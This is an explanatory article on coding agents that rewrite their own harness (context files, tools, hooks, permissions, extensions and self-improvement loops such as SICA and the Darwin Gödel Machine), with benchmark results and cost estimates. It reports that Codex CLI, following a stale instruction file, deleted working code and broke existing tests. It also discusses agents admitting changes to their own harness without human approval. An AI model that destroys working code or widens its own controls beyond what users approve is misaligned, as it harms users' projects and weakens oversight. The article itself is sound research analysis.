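# Coding agents that rewrite their own harness: how fast they adapt, how much they may change, and who decides

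## What a coding-agent harness is, and what it means for an agent to change it

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads and edits a project's files, runs commands and acts on the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are well-known examples. The model only produces text. The harness is the software and configuration around the model that supply its instructions, turn some of its text into actions on a computer, and determine which actions are allowed. A harness includes tools, memory, a control loop, permissions and usually a sandbox, which is a closed-off environment where commands run.

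Coding agents edit files, and most of a harness consists of ordinary files, so an agent can edit the harness it runs in. Self-modification means a change of this kind, which doesn't alter the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). Developers who allow it must decide how much of the harness the agent may change, how soon a change takes effect, and who approves it.

### One turn of a coding agent

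A request like "fix the tests" is not self-contained, as Raschka points out in *Components of A Coding Agent*, because it doesn't specify the project or how that project runs its tests. The harness therefore starts by building a context. It combines general instructions, tool descriptions and a summary of the workspace, then adds the recent conversation and the new request. The summary may draw on a context file, which contains project instructions and is loaded at the start of a session. Common names for this file are AGENTS.md and, in Claude Code, CLAUDE.md. The instructions, tool descriptions and workspace summary hardly change between turns, so an efficient harness caches them.

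The harness sends the context to the model, and the model replies with a tool request, such as a command to run in the shell. Before running anything, the harness checks that the tool exists, that the arguments are valid and that any file path lies inside the workspace. It also checks whether the user has to approve the request. Then it runs the command, shortens the output if it is long, adds the result to the transcript and calls the model again. This repeats until the model finishes or the harness reaches a limit.

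A harness can be very small. The page *SWE-bench Verified*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes one used for the coding test of that name, with a shell, two file-editing tools and a loop that reminds the model of its remaining token budget. Commercial products add much more. Osmani, in *Agent Harness Engineering*, includes subagents (further model loops that take on subtasks), recovery paths and hooks, which are pieces of code that the harness runs automatically at fixed events, such as before a tool call.

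### Seven functions and an update rule

Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, give the definition a formal shape. They write *H* for the harness, *M* for the model and *E* for the task environment, and they divide the work of *H* into seven runtime functions:

- agent loop and execution control, which makes the calls to model and tools and stops, cancels or recovers a run
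- tool and skill orchestration, which exposes what the model can call and loads skills (stored procedures, with or without scripts, for particular kinds of task)
- context construction, which prepares each input to the model
- memory and state management, which preserves information across calls or sessions
- context compaction, which summarizes or prunes material so that the input stays within the model's limit
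- scheduling and coordination, which assigns work to subagents and background tasks
- execution infrastructure, which covers sandboxes, permissions, approvals, storage, logs and the adapters that connect the model

One module may perform several of these functions. Execution infrastructure contains the limits within which the other six operate.

A run produces a rollout τ, the record of what happened, and a scorer *J* assigns it an outcome *y*:

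τ ~ Run(*M*, *H*, *E*),  *y* = *J*(τ)

In round *k* the current harness, *H*<sub>k−1</sub>, generates a batch of rollouts *B*<sub>k</sub>, complete with outcomes and any other feedback. The next harness follows from the two together:

*H*<sub>k</sub> = Update(*H*<sub>k−1</sub>, *B*<sub>k</sub>)

The new harness depends on the old one and on what happened while the agent worked under it. The model *M* stays the same. Update combines diagnosis, proposal, assessment and admission, where admission is the decision to keep a proposed change and load it in later runs. If no proposal is admitted, the harness stays the same (*H*<sub>k</sub> = *H*<sub>k−1</sub>). The agent may not edit the scorer *J*.

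Wei and colleagues set two conditions for calling a change self-evolution. First, feedback from the system's own runs must drive the change, through a mechanism that remains in place for further updates. People may supply some of the feedback, and may have to approve the change before the system adopts it. Second, the system must store the change and load it in a later run. A log that only grows longer does not qualify, nor does a harness that summarizes old messages under fixed rules. An agent would qualify if it rewrote those rules in response to its failures and kept the new ones.

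In the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) draw the boundary differently. They count reuse within a single task as well as across tasks, and they require evidence that the retained update improved later work. Wei and colleagues use "self-improvement" only for a gain that a comparison has established. This second usage is more convenient because it lets us say that an agent changed its harness and got worse.

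The survey also distinguishes changing an agent from changing the program it works on. Repairing a faulty patch changes the program, and a passing test is evidence about the patch but little evidence that the agent will handle the next task better. A single repository can contain both the program and part of the agent's harness. For example, CLAUDE.md sits among the project's source files, and an agent can commit it along with an ordinary bug fix, but the harness will load it as instructions in the next session.

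### Text and code, session and disk

A text change edits something the model reads, such as a context file, a skill's instructions or a memory entry. A code change edits something the harness executes, such as a tool, a hook or the control loop. Wei and colleagues similarly divide changes into interpreted and executable ones, based on the role of the edited part rather than its file format. In their scheme, tidying the entries in a memory store is an interpreted change, while editing the functions that manage the store is an executable one. They also count a workflow script as interpreted if it only rearranges predefined operations, but editing that script is a code change under the first division because the harness executes it.

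Text in a harness works through the model, which may follow, misread or ignore it, while code runs whenever its trigger fires and does nothing otherwise. *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) tested Claude Code with the model Opus 5.5 on 30 GitHub issues. After each session, the researchers invoked /retro, a skill that has the agent review the session and propose harness changes for a person to approve. The agent made 125 proposals. The largest group was 38 executable checks, such as a hook that runs a style checker before each commit. Only nine of these could have reported a failure in the environment as it stood; nearly all the others needed tools that the container lacked, or would run only at a commit, and the sessions never made one. Another 65 proposals were for pointers, instructions and reference files, which are mostly text.

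Changing the text in a harness can greatly change what an agent does, even if the change is a single sentence. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents in projects whose AGENTS.md conflicted with the existing code. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from 9 existing files. When the experimenters restored the original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Agents can also react differently to the same file, as Claude Code rewrote existing code in none of its runs. Adding one sentence stopped the rewriting and raised the share of choices that matched the existing code from 0.8% to 88.3% for Codex CLI and from 7.5% to 94.4% for Claude Code.

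Changes to either text or code can be temporary or persistent. A tool created in the running process disappears when the process ends unless it is saved where the harness looks for tools at startup. Memory can also be temporary or persistent. Raschka describes harnesses that write both the full transcript and a shorter working memory to disk, so that a user can close a session and resume it later. A change that lasts only one session cannot damage the next one, but the agent then has to relearn the lesson.

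A harness's mutable surface (short for mutable control surface) consists of the parts that the agent can change and that later steps or sessions will load. It excludes any file that the agent can write but nothing loads.

### One fault and four remedies

SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, has its own test runner, `bin/test`. In one of the sessions that Treude and Baltes recorded, the agent first tried `pytest`, the usual runner for Python projects, which was not installed in the container. The agent then found `bin/test` and finished its work, but nothing in the harness would have kept it from trying `pytest` first again in the next session. A fix could be made at any of four layers.

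An agent can change its harness by adding a line to a context file. /retro proposed a two-line CLAUDE.md that named `bin/test`, noted that `pytest` was not installed, and listed the automatic checks to run before finishing. With the file in place, the number of later sessions that began with the failed `pytest` call fell from five out of five to none. The file affects which command the model chooses in one repository. It gives the agent no new ability, since the agent could already run `bin/test`, and a reviewer can read the whole change in a few seconds.

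The agent could instead write a wrapper tool, `run_tests`, that calls `bin/test` and returns the result. The model may still ignore the tool and run `pytest`. If it does use the tool, the wrapper determines what the model sees about a failure. Another SymPy proposal was a script that prints one line per failing test instead of the full error trace. This saves space in the context but may discard the detail that explains the bug. Reviewing the tool therefore means reading its code and considering what its output leaves out.

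The harness could use a hook to intercept every shell command and replace `pytest` with `bin/test`, so it would no longer matter which one the model chose. But a crude hook would also alter a command that only searches the project for the word "pytest", and it would pass along options that `bin/test` may not accept. If the hook were in the user's general settings, it would run even in projects where `pytest` is the correct runner. Problems would also be harder to diagnose unless the log recorded both the command the model requested and the one that ran.

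*A wider permission to install software.* Finally, the user or the harness could let the agent install `pytest`. Unlike the context line, the wrapper and the hook, which steer the agent towards something it could already do, this permission lets it do something new. Unless someone narrows the permission, it covers every other package too, and installing a package may run strangers' code with the agent's access to files and network. The permission also remains in force after `pytest` is installed. One proposal in the study covered both ends of this range, offering a CLAUDE.md pointer as the alternative to installing `pytest`.

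Each remedy reaches further than the one before it and leaves more for a reviewer to examine. But a remedy that reaches further doesn't necessarily do more damage in a bad case. For example, an out-of-date context file was enough to cause the 20 rewrites by Codex CLI.

### Measuring speed and openness

Adaptation time is the time from noticing a shortcoming to running with a changed harness, and adaptation speed is its inverse. It has four parts:

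*T* = *T*<sub>notice</sub> + *T*<sub>propose</sub> + *T*<sub>check</sub> + *T*<sub>load</sub>

In the SymPy case, the error message appeared as soon as the agent ran `pytest`, but /retro reviews a session only after it ends, so the failure wasn't recognized as a harness fault until then. Proposing changes took one retrospective, which in this study produced between two and six suggestions. Checking a change can take anywhere from no time to days. A person may approve two lines at a glance, whereas Treude and Baltes ran ten fresh sessions, five with the change and five without, to measure the effect of a single change on one later issue. How soon a change loads depends on which layer of the harness it affects. A context file takes effect when the next session starts, while a harness that can register tools as it runs could offer a new one on the next turn, though a cached part of the context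 would then have to be reprocessed.

Removing human approval shortens only the checking step, so it saves little time when another step is slower, as in a system that reviews its sessions once a week.

The mutable surface needs more than one measure. The first is which components the agent can edit, with the seven functions as a checklist. Counting files or lines would mislead, because a short edit to context construction changes the input to every later model call. Wei and colleagues accordingly define their broadest kind of code change by its control over interactions among components, regardless of how many files it touches. The second measure is how many later runs a change affects, which may be the rest of one session, all sessions in a repository, or the work of every team that shares a skill library. The third is what privileges the change carries: access to files, networks or credentials,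 or the right to install software. The four remedies differ on these measures.

| Remedy | Component changed | Later runs affected | Privilege added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in CLAUDE.md | Context construction | Sessions in this repository | None |
| Wrapper tool | Tool and skill orchestration | Sessions that load the tool | None, if existing limits apply to it |
| Command-rewriting hook | Execution control | Every session under the same settings | None, if it runs inside the sandbox |
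| Permission to install | Execution infrastructure | Every session under the grant | Installing software, often with network access |

An agent that can edit more of its harness, and load the edits sooner, may fix its shortcomings faster, but its behavior may also be harder to predict and its changes harder to review. Zhou and colleagues argue that an agent that adopts a change early uses fresh feedback but may rely on incomplete evidence, while waiting allows broader validation but delays the benefit. They add that deeper changes influence more decisions, are harder to attribute or reverse, and are not guaranteed to help.

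This claim needs testing, and parts of it could be wrong even if others hold. If a few lines of text deliver most of the gain, little is lost by barring changes to the rest of the harness. If bad changes are easy to spot and undo, accepting changes quickly may do little harm. According to the survey, a fair test compares the updated agent with a frozen copy under matched conditions. It uses held-out tasks, which played no role in producing the change, and counts costs and regressions (losses of things that worked before) as well as gains.

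### Two benchmarks

Much of the evidence on harness changes comes from two collections of tasks. One, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 problems from GitHub issues in 12 open-source Python repositories. The agent sees the issue and the code, and hidden tests check its fix. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its reviewers had found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem details from memory. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". It can still supply realistic tasks. Treude and Baltes took their issues from it, but they mainly measured what the agent did and treated the test score as a secondary outcome.

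Terminal-Bench, a joint project of Stanford University and the Laude Institute, covers a wider range of command-line work. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, each task has its own container, a human-written solution, and tests that check the container's final state. The current version, 4.0, has 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. For that release, the maintainers removed 8 tasks, repaired 19 and set a uniform limit of eight hours. They state that such changes require new runs, so scores from different versions are not comparable. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists a best score of 87.64% on that older version, by Claude Opus 5.5. Vals AI no longer runs that version on new models.

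The Terminal-Bench 2.1 results give a rough idea of how much a harness can matter. On the official leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the project's own harness, each with a margin of about two points. The model listed as Claude 5 Fable scores 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, a smaller gap that could be noise.

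## Adding tools and extensions during a session

A coding agent with a shell can already make its own tools by writing scripts, running them with ordinary commands, and reusing them when needed. It doesn't have to register the scripts with the harness. Some harnesses also let the agent load code into the harness itself. That code can do things a script can't, such as changing a command before it runs or removing text from what the model reads. Pi, an open-source coding agent by the developer Mario Zechner, allows both and is designed on the assumption that users will ask the agent to extend itself.

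### Pi's core and its extensions

In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, Zechner (2025) says he built Pi after using Claude Code for most of his work. Claude Code's system prompt and tools changed with every release, which broke his workflows. Pi gives the model four tools for reading files, writing files, editing files by exact replacement and running bash commands. The system prompt and tool definitions together take up under 1,000 tokens. A few lines of the prompt tell the model where to find Pi's documentation and to read it when a user asks about features or configuration. The instructions for changing the harness therefore use almost no context until a user wants a change. Bader, in *Pi*, counts eight built-in tools in the current version, with the same four on by default.

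An extension is a TypeScript module that Pi loads into its own process. It exports a function that registers whatever the extension adds, which may be a tool for the model, a slash command for the user, a connection to another model provider, or handlers for events. According to Pi's *Extensions*, handlers can step in at most points of a turn:

- Before a run starts, a handler can change sections of the system prompt, choose which tools are active or add context.
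- Before each request to the model, it can filter the conversation or alter the data that goes to the provider.
- Before a tool runs, it can change the arguments or block the call.
- After a tool runs, it can redact, annotate or replace the result.

In the SymPy case, one handler could turn `pytest` into `bin/test`, and another could shorten the error trace. *Pi* (Ronacher, 2026) describes a handler much like the first. Armin Ronacher, a developer who uses Pi almost exclusively, wants it to manage Python packages with `uv` instead of `pip`. He has a skill that he hopes will steer the model towards `uv`, and an extension that intercepts calls to `pip` and `python` and redirects them. Because the extension is code, it works whichever command the model picks.

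Extensions can also affect one another. Handlers run in the order Pi loads them, and for many events each handler receives the previous one's output. A new extension can therefore change the effect of an old one without changing its code, and a reviewer who reads only the new file may miss this. Extensions have the same access to the computer as Pi, which runs commands without asking for permission.

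### Write, reload, call, revise

Suppose a user asks Pi for the `run_tests` tool from the SymPy example. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The agent reads the documentation and one of the example extensions that come with Pi. It then writes a TypeScript file containing the tool's name, a description for the model, a schema for the arguments and the function to run. Pi loads TypeScript directly, so there is no separate compilation step.
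2. The `/reload` command makes Pi shut down the running extensions, load the new code and start the extensions again within the same session.
3. The next request to the model includes the new tool, and the model calls it.
4. If the function throws an error, Pi returns the error to the model as a failed result. The agent edits the file, and the cycle starts again.

According to an earlier edition of Pi's *Extensions*, `/reload` works for extensions in two folders, one for all of a user's projects and one inside each project. Files in either folder also load in later sessions, so an extension written halfway through a task persists unless someone deletes it.

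The fourth step depends on the tool reporting its own failures. If `run_tests` catches an error and returns an ordinary result, Pi passes it on as a success, and the agent has no signal that anything needs fixing. Reloading also erases whatever the old code held in memory, so an extension must store any data it needs to keep in the session file or elsewhere on disk. Pi allows commands, but not event handlers, to trigger a reload, because reloading from a handler could deadlock the program.

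Loading a tool takes little time but can increase token costs. Ronacher points out that with most model providers, changing the tool descriptions mid-session either discards the cached context or confuses the model about why earlier calls worked differently. Pi now records the original tool set at the start of the transcript and appends later changes. Some providers can't represent such a change, so Pi sends them a complete new version of the transcript, which can make the cache useless. Adding a tool late in a long session can then mean paying to process the whole conversation again.

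Debugging a tool also fills the context with material unrelated to the task. Pi stores each session as a tree, so when a tool breaks, Ronacher can open a side branch, have the agent repair the tool there, and then return to the earlier point. Pi adds a summary of the branch. The repair remains in place after the return because it is in a file, outside the conversation.

### Why write a tool instead of connecting one

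The usual way to give an agent more tools is to connect a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering tools to language models. Zechner objects to how much context the tool descriptions use. Playwright MCP, a popular server for controlling a web browser, adds 21 tools and 13,700 tokens of descriptions to every session, and Chrome DevTools MCP adds 26 tools and 18,000 tokens. He estimates that the descriptions take up 7% to 9% of the context window before any work starts, and many sessions never use most of the tools. He prefers command-line programs, each with a short README that the agent reads only when it needs the program.

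Ronacher cares more about fitting extensions to his own preferences. If he likes someone else's extension, he shows it to the agent and asks for a version with his changes. He wrote none of his extensions himself. Most are for him to use, not the model. One collects the agent's questions into an input box, another lists the files that a session has touched, and a third opens a code review on a side branch. Although he extends his agent constantly, the only extra tool he loads into the model's context is a to-do list.

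Zechner wrote in 2025 that Pi would never support MCP, but it now does. Parallel (2026) dates the built-in support to version 0.99, released on September 29, 2026, which also added a codemode tool and tool search. With codemode, the model writes a short JavaScript program that calls several tools from inside a sandbox. With tool search, the model finds and activates a tool when a task needs it. Both let Pi leave the full tool declarations out of the context, which addresses much of Zechner's complaint. Ronacher had already moved in this direction in August 2025. In *Your MCP Doesn’t Need 30 Tools* (Ronacher, 2025), he conceded that command-line tools have problems that are hard to solve and proposed MCP servers with a single tool that accepts code.

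The cost argument is therefore weaker than it was. The control argument still holds, because a user can have the agent rewrite an extension mid-session, while whoever maintains a connector decides how the connector behaves. But the user then has to maintain the extension or have the agent do it.

### An agent that put off building tools

bmo is an experimental coding agent that a developer at the networking company ngrok built and used for two weeks as his main agent. It started with three tools, which run a shell command, load a skill and reload the tool library. Four loops were supposed to improve it:

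- Whenever the agent ran into friction, it was to interrupt the task, build a tool, reload the library and use the tool at once.
- Throughout a session, it was to log the user's corrections and preferences.
- At the end of a session, it wrote down what had gone well, what had been slow and what to do differently.
- Every tenth session, it analyzed the previous ten, updated its memory file and built improvements from a list of deferred ideas.

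After nearly 100 sessions and eight maintenance passes, bmo had 11 new tools and seven skills. The system prompt told it to build tools immediately, but it had built or substantially improved only two while doing other work. The skill for logging corrections ran twice in more than 60 sessions, partly because the developer hadn't described it well enough in the system prompt. The end-of-session review, which had a fixed trigger, ran every time.

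When the developer asked bmo why it kept deferring tools, it replied that the maintenance pass gave it somewhere to put them, but a model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence. The developer thinks bmo gives an instruction at the top of a long context less weight than the user's latest message, which could be tested by moving the instruction. Whatever the cause, loading time (*T*<sub>load</sub> in the adaptation-time formula) was close to zero, and the delay was in noticing and proposing.

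It is less clear whether the new tools worked better than plain shell commands. The post reports success rates of 84% for `run_command`, 87% for a file reader, 93% for a code search, 100% for a directory listing and 80% for a tool that tests a development server. However, the telemetry in the same post shows 622 successes in 676 calls to `run_command`, or 92%. By that figure, the file reader is less reliable than the shell, and the code search is only a point better. The calls also differ in difficulty, so a tool with an 80% success rate can be well worth having if the shell usually fails at the same job. In the first week, bmo tried to test a development server with shell commands and left a process running, and the developer had to kill the session without getting an answer. A week later, one call to the new tool started the server, tested it and shut it down.

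### Letta's mods

Letta, a company that develops agents with long-term memory, modeled its "mods" on Pi's extensions. Mods are code that the agent writes for its own harness, Letta Code. They can add tools, commands and interface elements, and change how the harness assembles or compacts the context. For example, if an agent keeps losing track of the time, a mod can attach a timestamp to each message from the user. With only a note in its memory, the agent would still have to work out the time on every turn.

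Letta expects agents to write the mods and users to switch them on or off. Every file in the mods folder is on by default and takes effect after `/reload`, so users accept whatever the agent puts there unless they switch it off. Letta Code can also develop a mod from feedback. The user describes a behavior, such as citing memory files in a fixed format, the agent generates a test environment for it, and a learning command then uses that environment to develop the mod. Because the agent produces both the mod and its test, the same misreading of the request could end up in both. Letta's announcement gives examples of mods but no measurements of their effect.

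| System | What the agent can change | When a change takes effect | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | Tools, commands, event handlers, prompt, interface, model providers | After `/reload`, in the same session | Files in the extension folders |
| bmo | Tools, skills, memory file | After a tool reload, or after maintenance every tenth session | Tool library, skills and logs |
| Letta Code | Tools, commands, interface, context assembly, compaction | After `/reload` | Files in the mods folder |
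| Live-SWE-agent | Scripts that it runs from the shell | At the next command | Nothing |

### Live-SWE-agent

The developers of Pi, bmo and Letta Code describe what their agents can build, but they don't compare the same agent with and without self-made tools. *LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison, starting from mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines that gives the model only bash. The agent could use up to 250 steps and $3 on each issue, and it submitted one patch per issue.

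They changed only the text that the model reads. The opening prompt now explains how to write a tool as a Python script and run it. It tells the model to make at least a simple editing tool, and it allows tools that are useful only for the current issue. The harness also adds a request to the output of each command, asking the model to reflect on its steps and decide whether a tool would help. The request includes a reminder that a tool can be useful even if bash could do the same job. If the output reaches 10,000 characters, the harness shortens it and replaces the request with a warning that suggests narrower commands or a tool that shows fewer lines.

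The agent that Xia and colleagues describe as evolving its own scaffold never changes the scaffold's code. A new tool is a script that the model runs through bash, so it needs no reload and adds nothing to the tool definitions at the start of the context. The agent discards its tools when it finishes the issue, so it doesn't meet Wei and colleagues' condition that a later run must load the change. Zhou and colleagues, however, do count reuse within a task.

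Many of the scripts edit, view or search files. One editing tool prints a warning if the text it should replace isn't in the file. The standard command `sed` changes nothing in that case but still returns a success code, so the model may carry on as if the edit had worked. A search tool skips irrelevant folders, prints the lines around each match and stops after 20 matches. Other tools were written for a single project. For a library catalog, the agent wrote a reader for MARC, a format for bibliographic records, because the test files used that format and some were binary. For a project in the Go language, it wrote an analyzer that finds definitions, references and imports, and it then solved an issue that the best earlier agent had failed to solve.

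On the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, all four models did better with self-made tools.

| Model | Solved with bash only | Solved with self-made tools | Average cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04, then $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28, then $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56, then $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46, then $0.48 |

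The benchmark's flaws and the models' memorization of its fixes make the absolute scores doubtful, but they affect both columns, so the differences are more informative. For GPT-5, the tools added no cost. With them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 24 more issues for about $60 more, or $2.50 for each additional issue. That is about three times its average of $0.79 per solved issue with bash alone, but still little if the alternative is paying a programmer.

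The gains on other benchmarks were similar in size. On SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 harder problems in four programming languages, Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 45.8% at $0.73 each. SWE-agent, a handcrafted harness of nearly 7,000 lines, has a leaderboard score of 43.6% with the same model. On 50 problems from a multilingual version of SWE-bench, the score rose from 40% to 46%, a difference of three problems, and the average cost rose from $0.59 to $0.66. Live-SWE-agent also solved 65.0% of 60 issues, against 56.7% for the best of three agents that rewrite their harness between tasks. That agent had needed 512 hours of search beforehand. Xia and colleagues took the other agents' scores from earlier work, so other differences between the systems may account for part of that gap.

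To find out what produced the gain, Xia and colleagues ran Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified. With bash only, it solved 31. When the opening prompt explained tool-making but no reminders followed, it made 2.92 tools per issue and solved 32. With a reminder after each step, it made 3.28 tools per issue and solved 38. Most of the gain therefore came with the reminders, although they added only about a third of a tool per issue. Xia and colleagues believe that the reminders lead to tools better suited to the issue. But asking the model to review its steps might help even if it makes no tool, and they didn't test reminders without tool-making. The sample is also small. The total gain was 14 percentage points on these 50 issues, but only 4.8 on all 500.

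The result fits what happened with bmo, which had its instruction to build tools at the top of the context and mostly didn't follow it during other work. Live-SWE-agent repeats the instruction next to the newest output, where it should have the most influence if the ngrok developer's explanation is right.

Weaker models can do much worse when they have to make tools. On the same 50 issues, GPT-5-Nano's success rate fell from 44% to 14%. It didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. GPT-5-Mini solved one fewer issue, while GPT-5 solved four more. Xia and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more. Results on the full benchmark support this less clearly, because Gemini 3 Pro, the best model with bash alone, gained the same 3.2 points as GPT-5-Mini. As a share of the issues each model had failed with bash alone, the gains were 8% for GPT-5-Mini, 10% for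 GPT-5, 16% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 12% for Gemini 3 Pro. It is safer to conclude that a model needs a certain level of ability before it should make tools at all.

### When a self-made tool pays for itself

Live-SWE-agent's tools have to earn back their cost within one issue. If the harness keeps a tool, later tasks can share the cost. Let *c* be the extra cost of the task on which the agent makes the tool, and *s* the saving each time a later task uses it. After *n* later tasks, the net saving is *ns* − *c*, so the tool has paid for itself once

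*n* > *c*/*s*

Wei and colleagues reproduce figures from Pan (2026) that give a rough estimate of how DSH Everything, a plugin that lets Codex create tools while it works and keep them for later tasks, affects tool calls, tokens and time. The tasks simulate office work with spreadsheets from a company's regional branches, which differ in language and content but need similar calculations. On the first task, Codex made one tool for looking up many values at once and another for summarizing. Tool calls fell from 13 to 3, but tokens rose from 41,119 to 47,572 (15.7%) and time from 15.49 to 24.00 seconds (54.9%). The extra tokens presumably went into writing the tools.

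A separate series gives the cumulative difference between working with and without the plugin. Subtracting each row from the next gives the difference on each task.

| Task | Cumulative tokens | Tokens on this task | Cumulative time | Time on this task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4,895 | +4,895 | +6.74 s | +6.74 s |
| 2 | −19,907 | −24,802 | −3.97 s | −10.71 s |
| 3 | −47,375 | −27,468 | −8.44 s | −4.47 s |
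| 4 | −77,542 | −30,167 | −13.87 s | −5.43 s |
| 5 | −110,351 | −32,809 | −22.97 s | −9.10 s |

The two sets of figures differ on the first task's overhead: the totals imply an extra 6,453 tokens and 8.51 seconds, while the series begins with 4,895 tokens and 6.74 seconds. Wei and colleagues leave the difference unresolved and caution against treating the two as one record. On the second task, *c*/*s* is 0.20 for tokens and 0.63 for time using the smaller first-task figures, and 0.26 and 0.79 using the larger ones. All four values are below 1, so one reuse is enough to break even with either set. The result for time is less secure, because at the third task's saving of 4.47 seconds, it would take two reuses to recover the larger overhead.

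An agent can also use the ratio when it doesn't know whether a similar task will follow. If at most one will, making the tool saves tokens on average when the chance of that task exceeds roughly 20% to 26%, and saves time when the chance exceeds roughly 63% to 79%. A user who is waiting for an answer therefore has reason to want the tool built later, even though the token budget favors building it now.

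These thresholds come from a single series without repeated runs, and a difference of a few seconds could come from one slow model response. The figures don't show whether the work was equally good with and without the tools, and a tool that gets the totals wrong can use just as few resources. The workload is also close to ideal for such tools, since the same calculation recurs every time. Wei and colleagues want repeated runs with matched budgets and quality before crediting the plugin with the savings.

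The formula also leaves out the tokens used to keep a tool available. Zechner's two MCP servers use between 650 and 700 tokens of description per tool. At that rate, a library the size of bmo's, with 11 new tools, would add over 7,000 tokens to every request, though caching lowers the price. A session without spreadsheet work would still include the spreadsheet tools' descriptions and get no savings from them. Scripts that the agent looks up when it needs them avoid most of this overhead, and so does deleting what is no longer useful, as Ronacher does with his skills.

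## Rewriting the harness between tasks and keeping what scores better

Pi, bmo and Letta Code let an agent load a new tool without testing whether the tool helps. A slower approach is to change the harness between tasks, run the changed version on test tasks and keep it only if it scores well enough. Six systems do this without a person approving each edit: the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA, April 2025), the Darwin Gödel Machine (May 2025), the Huxley-Gödel Machine (October 2025), Meta-Harness and Hyperagents (both March 2026), and Self-Harness (June 2026).

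### The loop

The details vary, but the basic algorithm is the same:

1. Run the current harness on a fixed set of tasks. Store each outcome and trace, the record of messages, tool calls and results.
2. Pass this material to a proposer, a model or agent that looks for causes of failure.
3. Have the proposer edit the harness.
4. Run the edited harness on the tasks and score it.
5. Keep the edited version if it passes the admission rule. Otherwise discard it.
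6. Pick one of the versions kept so far and repeat.

The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that such a proof is impossible in practice for an agent built on a language model. Even a tool as obviously useful as a test runner may confuse an agent if the tool was tuned for a different setup. The loop therefore relies on test scores, and most of the adaptation time goes into checking, because step 4 can take dozens or hundreds of runs for a single edit.

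Wei and colleagues sort such methods by what they modify, how they generate candidate revisions and how they decide which to keep. For the first five steps to work well, a designer must also decide which version to edit next, who proposes the edit and how much of the record the proposer can read.

### Which version to edit next

The simplest policy is to build on the best version so far. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, store every version of SICA with its results, and the best one writes the next edit. It reads through the archive, picks an improvement and implements it in its own Python codebase, all of which it may change. "Best" refers to a utility that combines the benchmark score with cost and time:

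*U* = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

Cost lowers utility, up to a cap of $10 per problem. The harness stops the agent after 300 seconds and halves that run's utility. With these weights, an agent that gives up immediately at no cost gets a utility of 0.5 on a problem, as much as an agent that solves it for $10 in just under 300 seconds.

On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, SICA's score rose from 17% to 47% by the ninth edit, fell to 27% at the 13th, then reached 53% at the 14th and 51% at the 15th, the last. Under this policy, a bad version uses up one iteration, but the next edit can start from the best version again. Robeyns and colleagues found that the first features often shaped later ones, so a run that began with a heavy focus on something like caching open files tended to produce more variations on it.

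The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every version that still runs and can still edit code, and any of these, including older and weaker ones, may become the parent of the next. A version's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. The chosen parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, describes one feature to add, and implements it as it would any other coding task. The main experiment produced 80 new agents, one per iteration.

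The final agent's ancestors include two versions, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A search that only built on the best version would probably have missed this path. Jenny Zhang and colleagues also tested a variant with no archive, which always edited its latest working version, even when the latest edit had lowered the score. It did worse. This result shows that being able to go back to earlier versions helps, but it doesn't show that a full archive beats SICA's policy of returning to the best version.

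An agent's own score may also be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wang, Piekos and colleagues, therefore uses a measure called clade-level metaproductivity. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the name comes from Huxley's notion of a clade, an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 24 each, while agent B solves 27 and its two children solve 33 each. A scores higher than B, but pooling each agent's results with its children's gives 43% for A's clade and 52% for B's, so a search guided by clades would favor B.

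This approach is based on a theorem, described in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), that access to the true value of the measure is enough to simulate a Gödel machine under certain assumptions. A real search can only estimate that value from descendants it has already created and tested. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the system scored 56.7% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. This system is the agent with 512 hours of search in Xia and colleagues' comparison.

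### Who proposes the edit, and from what evidence

In SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent edits its own code. The hope is that an agent that gets better at coding will also get better at improving itself. To test this, Jenny Zhang and colleagues ran a variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the original agent, rather than the improved versions, wrote every edit. Its scores rose at first and then leveled off, while the full system kept improving.

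The Darwin Gödel Machine still can't change how it maintains its archive or selects parents. It also relies on skill at the task and skill at self-editing improving together, which is plausible only if the task is coding. Getting better at grading essays, for example, doesn't make an agent a better programmer. *Hyperagents* (2026) addresses this by putting the agent that does the task and the agent that generates new versions into one editable program. The system can then rewrite how it makes future changes. These rewrites are harder to score because they may affect only the quality of later versions, not the current version's task performance.

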